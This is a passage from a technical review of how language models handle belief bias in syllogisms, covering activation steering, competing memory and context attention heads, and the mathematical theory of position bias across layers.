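They then steered each judgement with its own vector, always pushing against the model's answer. For example, they added the validity vector if the model was going to answer "invalid" and subtracted it if the model was going to answer "valid". They measured success by steering power, which is close to 1 when the push reliably moves the model to the other answer and close to 0 when it has no effect. For both vectors, steering power was near 0 in the early layers and near 1 in the late ones.

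In the layers where steering worked well (steering power above 0.75), the validity and plausibility vectors pointed in partly the same direction. Their average cosine similarity was 0.48 to 0.64 in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B, depending on the model and the prompt. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a similarity near 0.

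Two vectors from other classification tasks served as controls. One task was about hypernymy, the relation between a category and a broader one that contains it, and the other was about whether a request was harmful. The similarity between these vectors and the validity vector was between -0.17 and 0.13, so the overlap between validity and plausibility isn't something that any two yes-or-no tasks would produce.

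If the overlap causes belief bias, models with more of it should be more biased. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this with a regression on 57 combinations of model, prompt wording and prompting style. The fitted equation, apart from a small adjustment for each model, is

CE = −0.260 + 0.188 × (1 without chain of thought, 0 with it) + 0.557 × similarity

At a similarity of 0.6, this predicts a content effect of 0.26 without chain of thought and 0.07 with it. The slope for similarity is statistically significant (p = 0.017) but imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.10 to 1.01. It is also modest, since raising similarity from 0.48 to 0.64 increases the predicted content effect by 0.09, about half as much as removing chain of thought does. The 57 points come from ten models in three families, so they carry less information than 57 independent points would.

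### Steering one judgement with the other's vector

A correlation across models could have other causes, so Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to change validity judgements with the plausibility vector, and plausibility judgements with the validity vector. Both interventions worked in some of the late layers. In nine of the ten models, at least one layer had steering power above 0.75 across tasks, while in Qwen3-4B it reached only about 0.5. Qwen3-14B, which is less biased than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, also had fewer layers where steering transferred.

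So activity along the plausibility direction can change a model's verdict on an argument, but largely because the two vectors are similar. If their cosine similarity is 0.6, adding one unit of the plausibility vector also adds 0.6 units along the validity direction, which could be enough to change the answer on its own. Cross-steering therefore mainly shows that the overlap affects the output, and adds little separate evidence.

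The steering experiment also doesn't show how large the effect is in ordinary use. The steering vector reflects the whole distance between statements the model treats as true and statements it treats as false. When a model judges an argument about pines, the believability of the conclusion may move the activations much less than that. A closer test would measure how far believable conclusions shift the activations along the plausibility direction during the validity task, remove only that shift, and check whether the content effect disappears.

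### Chain of thought removes the bias but not the overlap

The average content effect across the ten models was 0.23 when they answered directly and 0.05 when they reasoned first. The reasoning prompt left room for written reasoning, unlike the prompt Poddar and colleagues used. The regression excludes three combinations of a small model and a prompt because the model mostly answered directly despite being told to reason first.

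The vectors, however, were about as similar with chain of thought as without it (p = 0.625 for the difference), and cross-steering still worked. According to the regression, similarity would have to drop by about 0.3 to account for a fall of 0.18 in the content effect, but no drop close to that size occurred. A model can therefore have strongly overlapping vectors and almost no belief bias, so the overlap can't be sufficient to cause the bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues list the difference between the two conditions among the things their analysis doesn't explain.

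The findings may be compatible if the overlap shifts the model's logits by a constant amount, which changes the answer only when the logical evidence is weak. Suppose a believable conclusion adds 1 to the logit of "valid" minus the logit of "invalid", and an unbelievable one subtracts 1. If the model answers at once, the logic of a valid argument might add only 0.5, so an unbelievable conclusion brings the total to -0.5 and the model answers "invalid". If written reasoning raises the logic's contribution to 4, the total is 3 and the model answers correctly, although the unbelievable conclusion still subtracts 1.

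The activations are consistent with this. When Bertolazzi and colleagues plotted them in three dimensions, many of the direct answers lay close to the boundary between "valid" and "invalid", while the answers after chain of thought formed tighter groups far from it. Owusu and Feldman similarly reported that confident models were less susceptible to anchoring. If the explanation is right, believability should have little effect even on direct answers when the model strongly prefers either "valid" or "invalid". Researchers could check this from the logits alone.

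The explanation also resembles the dual-process theory of human belief bias, in which slow deliberation can override quick intuition. But the vectors describe the network only just before it answers. After a chain of thought, the text already contains much of the reasoning, and the computation at the last token may do little more than reproduce its conclusion.

### A concept of validity or a general "yes"

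Another problem is that the vectors come from the point where the models are about to output "valid" or "true", which are both positive answers. The two vectors might overlap because each contains the same general "yes", while the network keeps its assessments of logic and fact separate until the very end. Steering works only in the late layers, which fits this reading because the network is more likely to be selecting an output there than evaluating the argument.

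The controls don't establish whether the validity and plausibility vectors both contain a "yes" component. The harmfulness vector would lack one either way, because "harmful" and "harmless" don't express agreement or disagreement. The hypernymy vector would contain one only if its two answers amount to accepting and rejecting a claim.

A shared "yes" could still cause belief bias, because an unbelievable conclusion would weaken that "yes" and make the model less likely to answer "valid". But the remedy would be different, because the network would mix validity with plausibility when it turns a judgement into a word, and the judgement itself could be sound.

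Reversing one of the questions would separate the two explanations. If researchers ask whether an argument is invalid, a model that considers it valid has to answer "no". A vector that represents validity would stay aligned with plausibility under the new question, while a vector that represents "yes" would reverse direction. Researchers could also replace the answers with arbitrary labels, such as two colours, and change which label means "valid" from prompt to prompt.

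### Adding a vector to remove the bias

Bertolazzi and colleagues also built a vector to reduce the bias. They averaged the activations over all the validity prompts and subtracted the average over all the plausibility prompts. They expected this to push the network towards features specific to judging arguments and away from those it uses to judge facts. They tested five scaling factors on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B and chose 1.5. They added the scaled vector at layer 43 of 64 in the 32B model and layer 26 in the 14B model.

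The published results give overall accuracy and the content effect. Because overall accuracy is the plain average over the four kinds of argument, we can use these two figures to calculate the models' accuracy on congruent arguments and on incongruent ones, where logic and believability conflict. Congruent accuracy equals overall accuracy plus half the content effect, and incongruent accuracy equals overall accuracy minus half of it.

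| Model | Accuracy (%) | CE | Congruent (%) | Incongruent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before | 81.62 | 0.348 | 99 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, after | 82.21 | 0.072 | 86 | 79 |
| Qwen3-14B, before | 86.54 | 0.213 | 97 | 76 |
| Qwen3-14B, after | 96.70 | 0.043 | 99 | 95 |

In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the vector raised accuracy by 14 or 15 points on incongruent arguments and lowered it by 13 points on congruent ones. The model's mistakes no longer depended much on believability, but it made almost as many of them. That would be a good result for fairness between arguments but a disappointing one for logic.

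Qwen3-14B really did improve if its reported accuracy of 96.70 percent is correct, but that figure could be a copying error. The paper reports the same accuracy for Qwen3-14B with chain of thought, while its full results give 98.47 percent for that condition. The 96.70 figure was still in the third version of the preprint.

An average accuracy of 96.70 percent would also be surprisingly good for a vector that is the same for every argument. If the vector only made "valid" more likely across the board, it could correct valid arguments that the model had rejected, but it could not improve accuracy on invalid ones, which was 90.83 and 97.06 percent before the intervention. Even if it corrected every error on valid arguments and caused no new ones, the average would be 97.0 percent. The vector would therefore have either come within about 0.3 points of this limit or done something subtler than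 making "valid" more likely.

The same method reduced the content effect in the other eight models, often to near zero, and in many cases improved accuracy. Bertolazzi and colleagues kept the factor of 1.5 but chose each model's layer to lower the content effect with at most a small loss of accuracy, which favours good results.

### Steering towards correct answers

*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested eight instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families on about 16,000 syllogisms generated from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Linear probes decoded validity and plausibility best from activations about three-quarters of the way through each network, so the researchers intervened at the last token in the third quarter of the layers.

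Their vector is the average activation on arguments the model judged correctly minus the average on those it got wrong. They added it with a strength α between -3 and 3. The table shows the results without worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy and content effect are in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Content effect before | Content effect after | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
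| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.17 | 73.56 | 44.04 | 6.35 | -0.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.79 | 77.79 | 17.50 | 17.50 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.27 | 85.10 | 30.77 | 14.04 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 73.27 | 74.13 | 32.43 | 20.83 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.00 | 83.27 | 8.46 | 1.92 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 75.67 | 77.79 | 14.42 | 12.88 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.29 | 85.29 | 7.12 | 7.12 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.85 | 89.90 | 5.39 | 0.96 | -1.5 |

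Steering reduced the bias in six models, and in two no steering strength α was better than leaving the model unsteered. Valentino and colleagues seem to have chosen the best α using the same arguments they report results on, which would make steering look somewhat better than it is.

The best α was negative in two of the eight cases above, and in three of another eight where the prompt included worked examples, even though a vector that points from wrong answers to right ones should help when added. In the models that had not responded, Valentino and colleagues found that a negative α generally improved accuracy on valid arguments, and a positive α on invalid ones. A vector representing a general "yes" or "no" would have this effect. Subtracting the vector makes the model accept more arguments and adding it makes the model accept fewer, whether or not the arguments are valid.

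### The same name for two measures

This matters more because Valentino and colleagues measure the content effect by averaging two differences in accuracy, one between plausible and implausible arguments and the other between valid and invalid arguments at a fixed plausibility. Taking the differences as absolute values, we can compare their measure with that of Bertolazzi and colleagues on two imaginary models and one real one. All figures are in percentage points.

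| How the model answers | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, plausible | Invalid, implausible | CE (Bertolazzi and colleagues) | CE (Valentino and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "valid" | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| "Valid" if the conclusion is plausible | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 100 | 60.9 | 67.5 | 98.0 | 34.8 | 19.5 |

Valentino and colleagues' measure gives the same score to a model that ignores content and to one that relies only on content. It can't distinguish belief bias from a tendency to favor one answer, so part of the improvement from steering may come from correcting that tendency. The most striking example is Llama 3.2 1B, which had an accuracy of 58 percent and a content effect of 44.04. A model uninfluenced by believability would have the same accuracy and a content effect of 41.8 if it judged all the valid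 arguments correctly but only 16 percent of the invalid ones, or the reverse.

The two studies' results also differ for the one model they share. Valentino and colleagues found a content effect of 5.39 for Qwen2.5-7B, but applying their measure to the accuracies that Bertolazzi and colleagues report for the same model gives 35.6. The studies used different prompts and arguments. Valentino and colleagues' implausible examples include the claims that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, which are odd in a different way from the claim that all evergreens are pines. Whatever the reason for the gap, a model's measured belief bias can change from one set of syllogisms to another.

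A measure much like that of Valentino and colleagues is now in wider use. SemEval-2026 Task 11 is a competition in which research teams build systems to judge syllogisms without being swayed by their content. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes one of the entries, the organisers combine accuracy and content effect as

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

If the content effect (CE) is in percentage points, a system with 90 percent accuracy and a CE of 5 scores 32, so small differences in CE can change the score more than large differences in accuracy. Some teams avoided the problem by not relying on the language model alone. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) cites the contamination that Kim and colleagues reported as a reason to add formal verification.

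### A classifier that chooses the direction

For the models that had not responded to steering, Valentino and colleagues let the sign of α depend on the argument. Their method, K-CAST, stores the activations for a set of training arguments labelled as valid or invalid. For each new argument, it finds the most similar stored activations and predicts whether the argument is valid by a majority vote of their labels. It then steers the model towards that prediction.

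This raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B from 77.79 to 92.60 percent and cut its content effect from 17.50 to 4.04. On Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy stayed the same and the content effect fell from 7.12 to 5.19. A simpler version, which compares the new activation with one average each for valid and invalid arguments, did slightly better on Qwen2.5-3B but much worse on Llama.

The gain in Llama shows that its activations contain more information about validity than its answers reflect. Yuchi and colleagues found the same for numbers. It's less clear that K-CAST makes the model reason better. The vote classifies the argument as valid or invalid, using labelled examples built from the same kinds of syllogism, and steering then makes the model give that answer. A classifier that answered directly from the activations might do just as well.

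The other tests also suggest limits to steering. It increased the models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly they predict ordinary text, by 2 to 9 percent in English. On ProntoQA, a test of deduction from several premises, steering with the vector from the syllogisms raised Llama 3.2 1B's score from 49.6 to 53.6 percent and Qwen2.5-7B's from 53.6 to 56.4 percent, but lowered Gemma 2 9B's from 62.2 to 52.2 percent. On Rulebreakers, which tests whether models notice when a formally valid inference conflicts with the facts, two of the three models got worse and the third stayed the same. Some loss would be expected there, since doing well on that test requires the attention to content that steering is meant to suppress.

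### Where the overlap comes from

None of these studies connects the attention heads in GPT-2 Medium with the directions in the larger models. Kim and colleagues identify the heads that suppress the middle term, but have only indirect evidence about which heads bring in world knowledge. Bertolazzi and colleagues can shift a model's verdict with the plausibility vector, but don't trace which components write plausibility into the residual stream at the last token. They conjecture that models learn to confuse validity with plausibility because most valid arguments in the training text also have true premises, but they didn't test this.

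Activation patching could link the heads to the vectors. Researchers would patch each head's output at the last position between two arguments of the same form, one with a believable conclusion and one without, and look for heads that change both the activations along the plausibility direction and the verdict. Heads that affect whether a model relies on stored knowledge or the prompt are obvious candidates, because a syllogism with a false premise requires the model to reason from a claim that contradicts what it learned in training.

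## Stored knowledge against the premises in the prompt

The argument "All labradors are canines, and all canines are cats, so all labradors are cats" is valid, but the model learned in training that canines are not cats. One explanation of belief bias is that the premises and this stored knowledge both affect the logits of the answer, and the model answers "invalid" when the stored knowledge has the stronger effect.

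Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, call this a failure of belief inhibition: the model cannot suppress what it knows when a premise contradicts it. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, arguments from six datasets and told them to reason only from the premises. On valid arguments, accuracy averaged 72 percent when the conclusion was true and 58 percent when it was false. The gap was widest for syllogisms, at 27 points. Among individual forms, it was small for simple ones such as "if A then B; A; so B" and exceeded 30 points for some that involve negation. The gap did not widen when arguments had more steps, so the models were probably not just losing track of long deductions. These results are consistent with a contest between stored knowledge and the premises, but they come only from the models' answers.

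### The contest as a sum

The contest is easiest to see in factual recall. After "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?", a model can take Rome from the prompt or Paris from its weights. Suppose the prompt favours Rome by c logits and stored knowledge favours Paris by m. Then

logit(Rome) − logit(Paris) = c − m

If c is 3 and m is 2, Rome is about 2.7 times as probable as Paris. If the model stores the fact more strongly and m rises to 4, Paris is about 2.7 times as probable as Rome.

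For a judgement of validity, the corresponding sum is

logit(valid) − logit(invalid) = L + B

L is the contribution of inference from the premises, which is positive if the conclusion follows. B is the contribution of stored knowledge, which is positive if the conclusion is believable. This has the same form as the earlier chain-of-thought example, and stored knowledge again causes an error only when B opposes L and is larger in magnitude. A third term could represent a general preference for one of the two answers.

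A sum is a reasonable starting point because every component adds its output to the residual stream. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) also found that models recall facts by adding several updates to the logits, some from heads that respond to the question's subject and others from heads that respond to the relation it asks about. But the sum is only useful if c and m come from separate parts of the network that behave consistently across prompts.

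### Memory heads and context heads

Early knockout studies suggested that some attention heads favour stored knowledge and others favour the prompt. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) took questions about capitals that each model answered correctly and put a false statement before them. In GPT-2 XL, they stopped the last token from attending to chosen parts of the prompt. Blocking attention to the false capital made the true one more probable, while blocking attention to the country's name in the false statement made the true capital less probable. They then found heads in the middle and late layers that favoured one answer or the other, and called them memory heads and context heads.

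Each head's score is how much the gap between the two answers changes when the head's output is replaced with its output on a prompt that has a placeholder instead of the false capital. Setting the outputs of the highest-scoring heads that favoured one source to zero pushed models toward the other source. Across eight models, removing heads that favoured the prompt raised the share of answers based on stored knowledge from 49.7 to 93.7 percent. Removing heads that favoured stored knowledge raised the share of answers based on the prompt from 50.3 to 88.8 percent.

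Jin and colleagues concluded that the heads are universal, because heads identified using capitals also worked on other facts. But in GPT-2 XL, the share of answers from stored knowledge rose from 59.2 to 97.9 percent for capitals and only from 41.5 to 53.1 percent for continents.

The heads that favour the true answer may do so by suppressing the false one, without retrieving the true one. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) traced most of the support for true answers in GPT-2 small to two heads that attend to the false answer in the prompt and lower its logit. Removing both cut the share of true answers from 4.13 to 0.65 percent. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) confirmed that GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B output true answers through this kind of suppression. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) argued that the heads suppress copying in general, since strengthening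 them can also suppress a true answer that appears in the prompt.

*Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that any token that has appeared in a prompt, even a random one, becomes more likely in the output. So part of c would remain if the prompt mentioned Rome without claiming anything about France.

### Heads that change sides

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) tested whether attention heads keep their roles when the conflict changes. The prompts contained no false statement, one false sentence, or a fluent paragraph supporting the same false answer. Li, Chen and Tong removed one module at a time from a 26-layer Gemma model and checked whether the true capital became more probable in all three conditions. It did for six attention blocks and one MLP, but for no complete layer. This test is strict, because removing almost anything hurts recall when the prompt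 contains nothing false.

The results for single heads are more informative because both prompts being compared contain a conflict. The table shows how the probability of each answer changed when Li and colleagues removed one of the four heads that had the largest effect on prompts with a single false sentence.

| Conflict and answer | Layer 8, head 0 | Layer 15, head 6 | Layer 9, head 3 | Layer 13, head 5 |
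|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence: prompt's answer | +0.18 | +0.16 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| Paragraph: prompt's answer | +0.04 | +0.08 | -0.17 | -0.13 |
| One sentence: stored answer | -0.03 | -0.04 | -0.08 | -0.03 |
| Paragraph: stored answer | -0.03 | -0.04 | +0.09 | +0.07 |

Two of the four heads reversed their effect. Li and colleagues call all four "context heads", although they would be memory heads by Jin and colleagues' definition, since removing them favors the prompt's answer. Under either label, a head's contribution depends on what earlier layers have written to the residual stream, so the same head can support c with one prompt and m with another.

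The effects of removing heads were also not additive. With the supporting paragraph, the probability of the true answer was 0.03 in the intact model, 0.12 after removing the best single head, 0.24 after removing the best three and 0.14 after removing the best ten.

Li and colleagues explain this with a toy transformer that has two layers, with one head in each, and learns both to recall facts and to repeat tokens. Its second head does both jobs. It attends to a token it could repeat with score C₁ and copies it with strength C₃. It attends to the subject of a stored fact with score C₂ and produces the associated answer with strength C₄. The stored fact wins if

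exp(C₂) × C₄ > exp(C₁) × C₃

If C₁ is greater than C₂ by 1, the stored association has to be more than 2.7 times as strong as copying. Because a head's attention weights sum to one, more attention to the repeated token leaves less for the subject. So c and m aren't independent in this model, although they are under the simple sum.

The first head helps the second find the token to repeat. When Li and colleagues remove the first head, the second stops copying and recalls the fact instead. If they also remove the second head because it looked like a context head in the intact model, they destroy the recall they wanted to promote.

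Their remedy is to run the model twice, recording the outputs of selected heads in the first run and adding scaled copies of those outputs in the second. They use four examples to select only heads that help under every kind of conflict. On six kinds of fact, this raised the Gemma model's accuracy with misleading paragraphs from 0.2 to 73.4 percent, compared with 42.4 percent for Jin and colleagues' method. Jin and colleagues' method also lowered accuracy on prompts with no false statement from 78.1 to 61.2 percent, which suggests that the heads it removes have other uses. Some heads do seem to have stable effects, but a search that uses one kind of prompt won't reliably find them.

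### What tips the balance

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated and extended the experiment in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) on 31 models from four families. It used 47,299 prompts that name a false capital before asking for the real one, and smaller sets for five other kinds of fact. Larger models tended to rely more on stored knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and the share of stored answers. But some small models lacked the relevant knowledge. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name any of the book authors even when the prompt contained no false answer, so their share of stored answers was close to zero.

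Models also tended to rely more on stored knowledge for countries whose names are common in text. The pattern was clear in 17 of the 31 models and absent in Qwen3-32B, perhaps because it was trained on enough text to learn even rare facts well. Further training after pretraining had no consistent effect. It lowered reliance on stored knowledge by 13 points on average in Qwen3 and raised it by 21 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3.

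The wording of the question mattered more than any of this. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with a sentence that begins "Of course, the capital of..." shifted the share of stored answers by 95 percentage points, though the paper's abstract gives the largest such shift as 80. Irrelevant text also had large effects. When Fouilhé and colleagues put a passage on plant cells between the false statement and the question, the share of answers Pythia-2.8B took from the prompt rose from 29 to 93 percent. The same passage lowered that share in some other models, by as much as 39 points.

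*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that researchers have been studying three different situations under the same name. In the first, the model sees one document, and the outcome depends on how coherent the document is. In the second, the document contradicts an answer the model has already given, and the outcome depends on how well the model knows the fact. In the third, the instructions specify which source to use.

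Jeripity Venkata tested the framework on 450 questions, such as who directed a certain film, and measured a fact's popularity by Wikipedia page views. The table gives the share of questions on which models adopted a false answer from a one-sentence document. The last column comes from a separate test on 100 of the questions, in which the models were also told that the document might contain errors.

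| Model | Document alone, obscure facts | Document alone, popular facts | After model's own answer, obscure facts | After model's own answer, popular facts | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.953 | 0.717 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.993 | 0.987 | 0.946 | 0.710 | 0.061 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.967 | 0.973 | 0.960 | 0.945 | 0.118 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.973 | 0.940 | 0.644 | 0.434 | 0.708 |
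| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.947 | 0.720 | 0.846 | 0.538 | 0.506 |

Popularity had the largest effect in Llama. After giving its own answer, Llama followed the document for 84.6 percent of the obscure facts and 53.8 percent of the popular ones. In a regression, the effect was significant in all five models, though weak in Gemini. Each unit increase in the logarithm of page views lowered the odds of following the document by 31 to 40 percent. The sum predicts this if m grows with how often the fact appeared in training.

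Llama fits the framework less well than Claude and GPT-5.5 do, because popularity affected its answers even when it was given only the document, where Jeripity Venkata expected no effect. Most of its drop therefore doesn't depend on having answered first. Popularity is also confounded with whether Llama could answer the question without the document. It answered only 49 percent of the questions correctly that way, and when a document contradicted it, it was more likely to abandon its wrong answers than its right ones.

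The framework accounts for a well-known disagreement. According to Jeripity Venkata, Longpre and colleagues reported in 2021 that models ignored a contradicting document about 47 percent of the time, while Xie and colleagues reported in 2024 that models followed one about 96 percent of the time. Longpre's group swapped a name in an existing passage, leaving other details that still fit the original name. Xie's group used fluent passages written to support the false answer. Jeripity Venkata did not vary the passages' coherence, but Fouilhé and colleagues did, and a fluent passage made the prompt's answer more probable in all 31 of their models.

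### From a true answer to a valid conclusion

In the factual recall experiments, the prompt contains the competing answer, so a head can support that answer by copying it. A syllogism requires the model to judge whether a conclusion follows, rather than which answer is true. No premise contains the verdict "valid", so the model has to work it out, and a head that copies "cats" from a premise contributes to the verdict only indirectly, if at all.

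Some arguments produce belief bias even though nothing in the prompt conflicts with stored knowledge. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have a false premise, but an invalid argument can have true premises and a true conclusion, as when someone concludes that all pines are evergreens because all pines are trees and all evergreens are trees. Stored knowledge may still push the model towards "valid" in such cases, but it doesn't contradict any of the premises. Conflict with false premises may help explain why most of the models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested were more biased on valid arguments, but it can't explain why the students tested by Evans and colleagues were more biased on invalid ones.

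Two behavioural results also fit badly with the idea that stored knowledge competes with the prompt in the same way in both tasks. Jeripity Venkata's models followed the false document essentially every time when told to use only the document, even for popular facts. Joishy and colleagues gave a similar instruction, and their models still lost 14 points when the conclusion was false. The models differed, and copying a name is easier than drawing an inference, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

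The other result concerns models that state their own belief first. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, this made most models more resistant to the prompt. When Joishy and colleagues asked models whether the conclusion was believable before asking whether it followed, however, the gap between true and false conclusions shrank from 14 points to 7. If stating a belief simply increased m, the gap should have grown. Perhaps a separate question about truth helps the model distinguish whether a conclusion is true from whether it follows.

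There is little evidence from model internals that the same heads act in both tasks. Kim and colleagues inferred that heads outside their syllogism circuit bring in world knowledge, but did not compare them with memory heads. Suppression could even have opposite effects in the two tasks. In factual recall, it lowers the logit of the prompt's answer, which favours stored knowledge. In Kim and colleagues' circuit, it lowers the logit of a repeated term so that the model can reach the conclusion the premises support.

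The closest evidence on changing the question comes from *Mechanist* (2026). An AI system for interpretability research gave Pythia models a conflicting context and asked either about the world or about what a person believes. The system found distinct "belief heads", so which heads matter may depend on the question as well as on the conflict.

Stored knowledge may also enter mainly through MLPs. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed vision-language models a picture of a wolf howling at the sun and asked them to complete "The wolf is howling at the". In LLaVA-NeXT, attention blocks tended to favour the answer from the image, while MLPs often favoured "moon". Reweighting 20 heads favouring each answer still shifted the model's answers, so heads matter too, but a search restricted to heads could miss much of m.

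### A knockout that would decide it

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would be a good model for a direct test, because it showed the strongest belief bias of the ten models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested. Researchers would first find its memory heads with a recall task about categories. For example, they would tell the model that all canines are cats and then ask what kind of animal a labrador really is. Following Li and colleagues, they would keep only heads that support the true answer both after a single false sentence and after a misleading paragraph.

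They would then replace the outputs of those heads with their averages while the model judges the validity of arguments about other categories. If the heads carry B, the content effect should fall towards zero, and accuracy on arguments made of nonsense words should stay the same, since B plays no part there. If that accuracy fell, it would mean that the replacement had damaged reasoning in general. Random heads from the same layers would serve as controls.

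If the knockout changes recall but not the content effect, the two tasks probably don't share those heads. Before concluding that stored knowledge isn't involved, researchers should repeat the test on MLPs and on heads chosen for their effect on syllogisms. If the content effect shrinks only for valid arguments, competition between stored knowledge and the premises would explain why models reject conclusions that follow from false premises, but not why they accept believable conclusions that don't follow.

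## Mathematical theory of position effects

Position effects could begin in the architecture, whereas belief bias has to come from training. Because only attention heads move information between token positions, researchers have worked out mathematically how the heads' effects combine over many layers. The results describe which parts of a prompt can most easily influence the answer, whatever the prompt is about.

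### The beginning, the middle and the end

Language models often use information at the beginning and end of a long prompt better than information in the middle, an effect called "lost in the middle". Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, credits Liu and colleagues with establishing this in 2023. They asked models questions about sets of documents, and accuracy followed a U shape as they moved the relevant document from the beginning of the prompt to the end.

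Some later studies didn't find it. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, noticed that studies reporting the effect had used prompts of up to about 6,000 tokens, while one that found none had used about 100,000. They suspected that the effect depends on how much of the context window, the longest input a model accepts, the prompt fills. They tested six instruction-tuned models, with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, on prompts that filled between 6 and 100 percent of the window. A short passage with the relevant facts stood at the beginning, in the middle or at the end, and unrelated text filled the rest. They then computed

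primacy = accuracy with the facts at the beginning − accuracy with the facts in the middle

recency = accuracy with the facts at the end − accuracy with the facts in the middle

Primacy and recency effects were both positive on average until the prompt filled about half the context window. Beyond that point, primacy dropped steeply while recency persisted, so the U shape became a preference for later text. When Llama-3-70B had to reason about facts in a full window, it did best with them at the end and worst with them at the beginning.

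Most of the position effect seems to arise when models try to find the facts. Each passage came with two questions, one that a single sentence answered and a harder one that required combining sentences. When a model got the simple question right, the passage's position affected its accuracy on the harder one much less.

### Multiplying attention over layers

The mathematical theory starts from the causal mask, which stops each token from attending to later ones. One layer's attention is a matrix A, in which row i lists the weights that token i gives to each position. Each row sums to one, and the mask sets the weights on positions after i to zero, so the first token can attend only to itself.

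From the second layer on, tokens attend to vectors that already mix in information from earlier tokens. To find how much of the input at one position reaches another, we have to add up all the routes between them, and multiplying the matrices does this:

P = A(T) × ... × A(2) × A(1)

The last row of P matters most, because the model predicts the next token from the last position. Suppose a prompt has three tokens, and each one spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the last token's weights on tokens 1 to 3 are 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. After two layers, its weight on token 1 is

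1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 11/18

The three terms correspond to the routes through tokens 1, 2 and 3. Token 2 can reach the end only through itself and token 3, so its weight is 5/18. Token 3 has a single route and a weight of 2/18. Token 1 gains weight because it feeds into all the others, even though no layer favours it.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that, in a model with only attention, every token's weight on token 1 approaches 1 as the number of layers grows, regardless of the text.

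The proof traces influence backwards. The trace starts at the last token and, at each layer, moves to a token chosen with probability equal to its attention weight. The causal mask allows moves only to the same token or an earlier one, so a trace that reaches token 1 can never leave. If the matrices that produce the attention scores are bounded, softmax gives every permitted token a weight of at least some positive number ε. The trace therefore has a probability of at least ε of reaching token 1 at each layer, and the probability that it is still elsewhere after T layers is at most (1 − ε)^T, which shrinks to zero as T grows.

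The proof only shows that the collapse happens eventually, but with uniform attention it is fast. For a long prompt, Chowdhury derived the density of influence at relative position x, where 0 is the beginning and 1 the end, after H layers:

density(x) = [ln(1/x)]^(H − 1) / (H − 1)!

According to this formula, the first tenth of the prompt has 10 percent of the influence after one layer, 33 percent after two, 80 percent after four and more than 99 percent after eight.

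### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a position that receives a disproportionate share of attention regardless of what the token there means. The first token of a prompt is the usual example. Wu and colleagues link sinks to their theorem through experiments in which Gu and colleagues changed the attention mask. When tokens could attend only to a window of recent tokens, the sink stayed on the first token of the whole prompt rather than moving to the first token of each window. When all tokens could attend to a fixed block at the start, every token in the block became a sink. Wu and colleagues extended their proof to both masks and found that influence collapses onto the same positions.

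The match is striking, but it doesn't explain why trained models give the first token large attention weights. A sink is a large weight within a layer, whereas the theorem concerns the product over all layers. In the three-token example, every layer spreads its attention evenly, so there is no sink, yet influence still accumulates on token 1. Chowdhury therefore overstates the result by calling this accumulation the true origin of attention sinks.

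### Adding residual connections

Trained transformers don't show the collapse that the attention-only theory predicts, and Wu and colleagues listed the mismatch as an open problem. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Residual-Aware Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute it to the missing residual connections, which carry the existing residual stream past each layer's attention. They therefore replaced each attention matrix with a mixture:

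R = (1 − λ) × I + λ × A

Here I is the identity matrix, which represents every token keeping only its own information. The coefficient λ is the size of the attention output divided by the combined size of that output and the stream. At each step, the trace now stays at the same token with probability 1 − λ and otherwise follows the attention weights.

If λ is 1/2 in the three-token example, the product over two layers expands into

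R × R = 1/4 × I + 1/2 × A + 1/4 × (A × A)

A quarter of the influence skips attention in both layers, half passes through attention once and a quarter passes through it twice. The last token's weights are 23/72, 17/72 and 32/72, which form a U shape. The table extends the example to four layers.

| Layers | Attention only: tokens 1, 2, 3 | Half identity, half attention: tokens 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
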